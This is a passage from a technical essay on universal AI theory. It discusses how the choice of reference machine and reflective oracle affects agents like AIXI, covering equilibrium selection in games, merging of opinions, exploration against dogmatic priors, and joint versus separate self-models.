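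Müller also argues, more generally, that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave an ambiguity, because strings can be renamed. Suppose we modify every machine so that it prints "0" where it used to print the million-bit string, and vice versa. The long string now has the high probability that "0" used to have. But the modified machines can imitate one another exactly as well as the originals could, so comparing how machines imitate one another gives us no reason to prefer the originals.

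This is a strong argument against deriving the choice of reference machine from computation alone. An embedded agent could still use the computer it runs on, but agents on different computers would then have different ideals, as bounded-optimal agents do.

### Choosing an oracle

Reflective agents require choosing an oracle as well as a reference machine. Wyeth and colleagues show that if the programs in a set query the oracle only about one another, any consistent answers about them can be extended to a complete reflective oracle. A single program that runs forever without making queries forms such a set, and any answers about it are consistent as long as the output probabilities they imply add up to 1. So every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle.

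The choice of oracle can change what an agent does. Suppose 80% of an agent's weight is on ordinary hypotheses, under which going left is worth 0.5 and going right 0.45. The other 20% is on a program that never halts. One oracle turns this program into a world that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent goes left first and 0 forever if it goes right first. Left is then worth 0.6 overall and right 0.36. Another oracle reverses these rewards, which makes left worth 0.4 and right 0.56. The two agents have the same reference machine and prior weights, but they choose different actions.

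Prediction again depends less on arbitrary choices. For every computable distribution, Wyeth and colleagues give a single program that produces it with any reflective oracle. The distribution's prior weight therefore has a lower bound that is the same for every oracle, and so is the resulting bound on the total penalty.

Among several agents, choosing an oracle can amount to choosing an equilibrium. Suppose two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 1 for certain. A stag is worth 3 to each hunter if both go after it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0. Each hunter should therefore choose the stag if the other is more than 1/3 likely to do so. Each runs a program that asks the oracle exactly this and follows the answer. Three sets of answers are consistent:

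- The oracle always answers yes. Both hunt the stag, and each gets 3.
- The oracle always answers no. Both hunt hares, and each gets 1.
- The oracle answers yes with probability 1/3. Each hunter then chooses the stag with probability 1/3, which is exactly the threshold, so the oracle is free to randomise. Each gets 1 on average.

These are the three Nash equilibria of the game. The programs query the oracle only about each other, so each set of answers belongs to some complete reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that with any reflective oracle, there are programs that play a Nash equilibrium of any computable game. In the hunters' game, the same two programs can play any of the three equilibria, depending only on the oracle.

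Wyeth suggests a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle for games between copies, but says he has not studied this. Such an oracle would presumably lead both copies to hunt the stag. The choice is harder if two friends want to meet but one prefers the theatre and the other the stadium. Each gets 2 for meeting at their preferred place, 1 for meeting at the other, and 0 if they go to different places. Neither equilibrium is better for both, so a rule for selecting the oracle would have to favour one friend or use some principle of fairness.

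The definition of the reflective universal inductor ρ includes a prior, but the prior doesn't always determine ρ. Suppose the prior gives a weight of 0.9 to a program that queries the oracle about whether ρ assigns a probability above 1/2 to the first bit being 1. The program outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 if it answers no. If the oracle answers yes, the probability is at least 0.9, so yes is correct. If it answers no, the probability is at most about 0.1, so no is also correct. In either case, a fixed-point argument like the one for reflective oracles should supply the oracle's remaining answers, which would give at least two inductors with the same prior.

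This prior is very lopsided. The existence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues does not show whether an ordinary simplicity prior can also have more than one inductor.

### Merging of opinions

The best evidence for invariance is that observers with different priors come to agree, which theorists call merging of opinions. By the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, two observers who see the same history end up with the same predictions if both gave the truth a positive prior weight.

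For example, two observers know that a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. One considers these equally likely, and the other gives odds of 999 to 1 against 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so 16 heads and 4 tails multiply them by 4¹², or about 17 million. The first observer's odds are then about 17 million to 1 and the second's about 17,000 to 1, so both assign a probability of almost exactly 0.8 to heads on the next toss.

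If 0.8 is correct, each toss provides 1.2 bits of evidence on average. A disagreement of 300 bits corresponds to odds of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ to 1, but around 250 tosses are enough to cancel it.

An agent's actions, however, affect which history it sees, so merging ensures only that it learns the value of its own policy. The dogmatic agent at the buttons has already learned this, since it expects 0.5 and gets 0.5. Another agent in an identical world, with a different reference machine, may press right, expect 1 and get 1. Both predict their own experience correctly, but the dogmatic agent never sees evidence that would lead it to act like the other.

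An agent can get the evidence by exploring. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, adds periods of exploration to Bayes-optimal behaviour, and its average shortfall goes to zero for any reference machine. A Thompson sampler also overcomes a dogmatic prior eventually, though this can take a long time. With a weight of 0.999 on ruin, it draws some other world about once in 1,000 draws. If it follows each draw for 44 steps, it waits about 44,000 steps on average for a draw that might lead it to try the other button.

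These agents achieve invariance by taking the risks that asymptotic optimality requires, but exploration doesn't remove the prior's effect on irreversible choices. Two Thompson samplers with opposite priors about the two doors will probably choose different doors, and one may be trapped forever.

In ergodic Markov decision processes, the prior's influence fades without extra exploration if the agent looks further and further ahead. A dogmatic prior can't have its usual effect there because no action leads to permanent ruin. But an embedded agent can't assume that its world is ergodic.

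### Joint and separate self-models

Another free choice is whether an agent has one joint model of itself and its environment, as self-reflective AIXI does, or two separate models, as Self-AIXI does. Wyeth shows that these are closer than they look if both use a reflective oracle. Let ξ now be the joint mixture over universes, ψ the mixture over environments and ζ the mixture over policies. The argument is short:

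1. A program can use ζ to produce actions and ψ to produce percepts. It is one of the universes in ξ, so ξ gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ψ and ζ give it together.
2. The percept probabilities from ξ define an environment that belongs to the class covered by ψ. The action probabilities from ξ define a policy that belongs to the class covered by ζ.
3. So ψ and ζ each give these percepts and actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ξ does. Multiplying the two fractions gives the reverse of the first step.

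Suppose the fraction in the first step is 2⁻²⁰ and each fraction in the third is 2⁻¹⁵. Then, however long the history, the joint model's total penalty is at most 20 bits more than the separate models' total and at most 30 bits less.

Wyeth concludes that the choice is essentially an inductive bias. An agent that starts with separate models can approximately learn that it is embedded, and an agent that starts with a joint model can learn that it isn't. Learning that it isn't embedded requires the oracle, because without it the joint mixture's predictions may not belong to the other classes. Nobody has proved the equivalence for ordinary AIXI, and joint AIXI's weaker guarantee in the copying environment is evidence against it.

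### Is agreement up to a constant enough?

Two sets of weights can agree up to a constant factor and still lead an agent to act differently. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, changing the weights of the four cases from 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.25 each made an evidential agent defect instead of cooperate. No weight changed by more than a factor of 2.5, which is less than 2 bits.

The standard is also too loose to exclude dogmatic priors. The dogmatic mixture gives every history at least ε/2 times the probability that the ordinary mixture does. The ordinary mixture also gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the dogmatic mixture's probability, because the dogmatic mixture is one of the environments in AIXI's class. The two therefore agree up to a constant factor, just as joint and separate self-models do. If such agreement were enough to make an agent canonical, an agent that always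 pressed left because it expected ruin otherwise would be canonical too.

Wyeth suspects that agents built from reflective mixtures won't be very dogmatic, because updating can easily override any structure in the prior. This is true of beliefs that the agent's experience tests, but a belief about an action's consequences can survive indefinitely if it stops the agent from taking that action.

A constant factor is enough when the relevant evidence arrives whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent can bet on the coin every day and sees how it lands whether or not it bets. After a few hundred tosses, agents whose reference machines are 300 bits apart will place the same bets, unless the odds make the two sides almost equally good. There is then a single ideal way to bet in the long run, and the choice of machine affects only how long agents take to reach it. But the twins play a single round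 and get no evidence about each other beforehand, so a factor of 2.5 in their priors can decide whether they cooperate.
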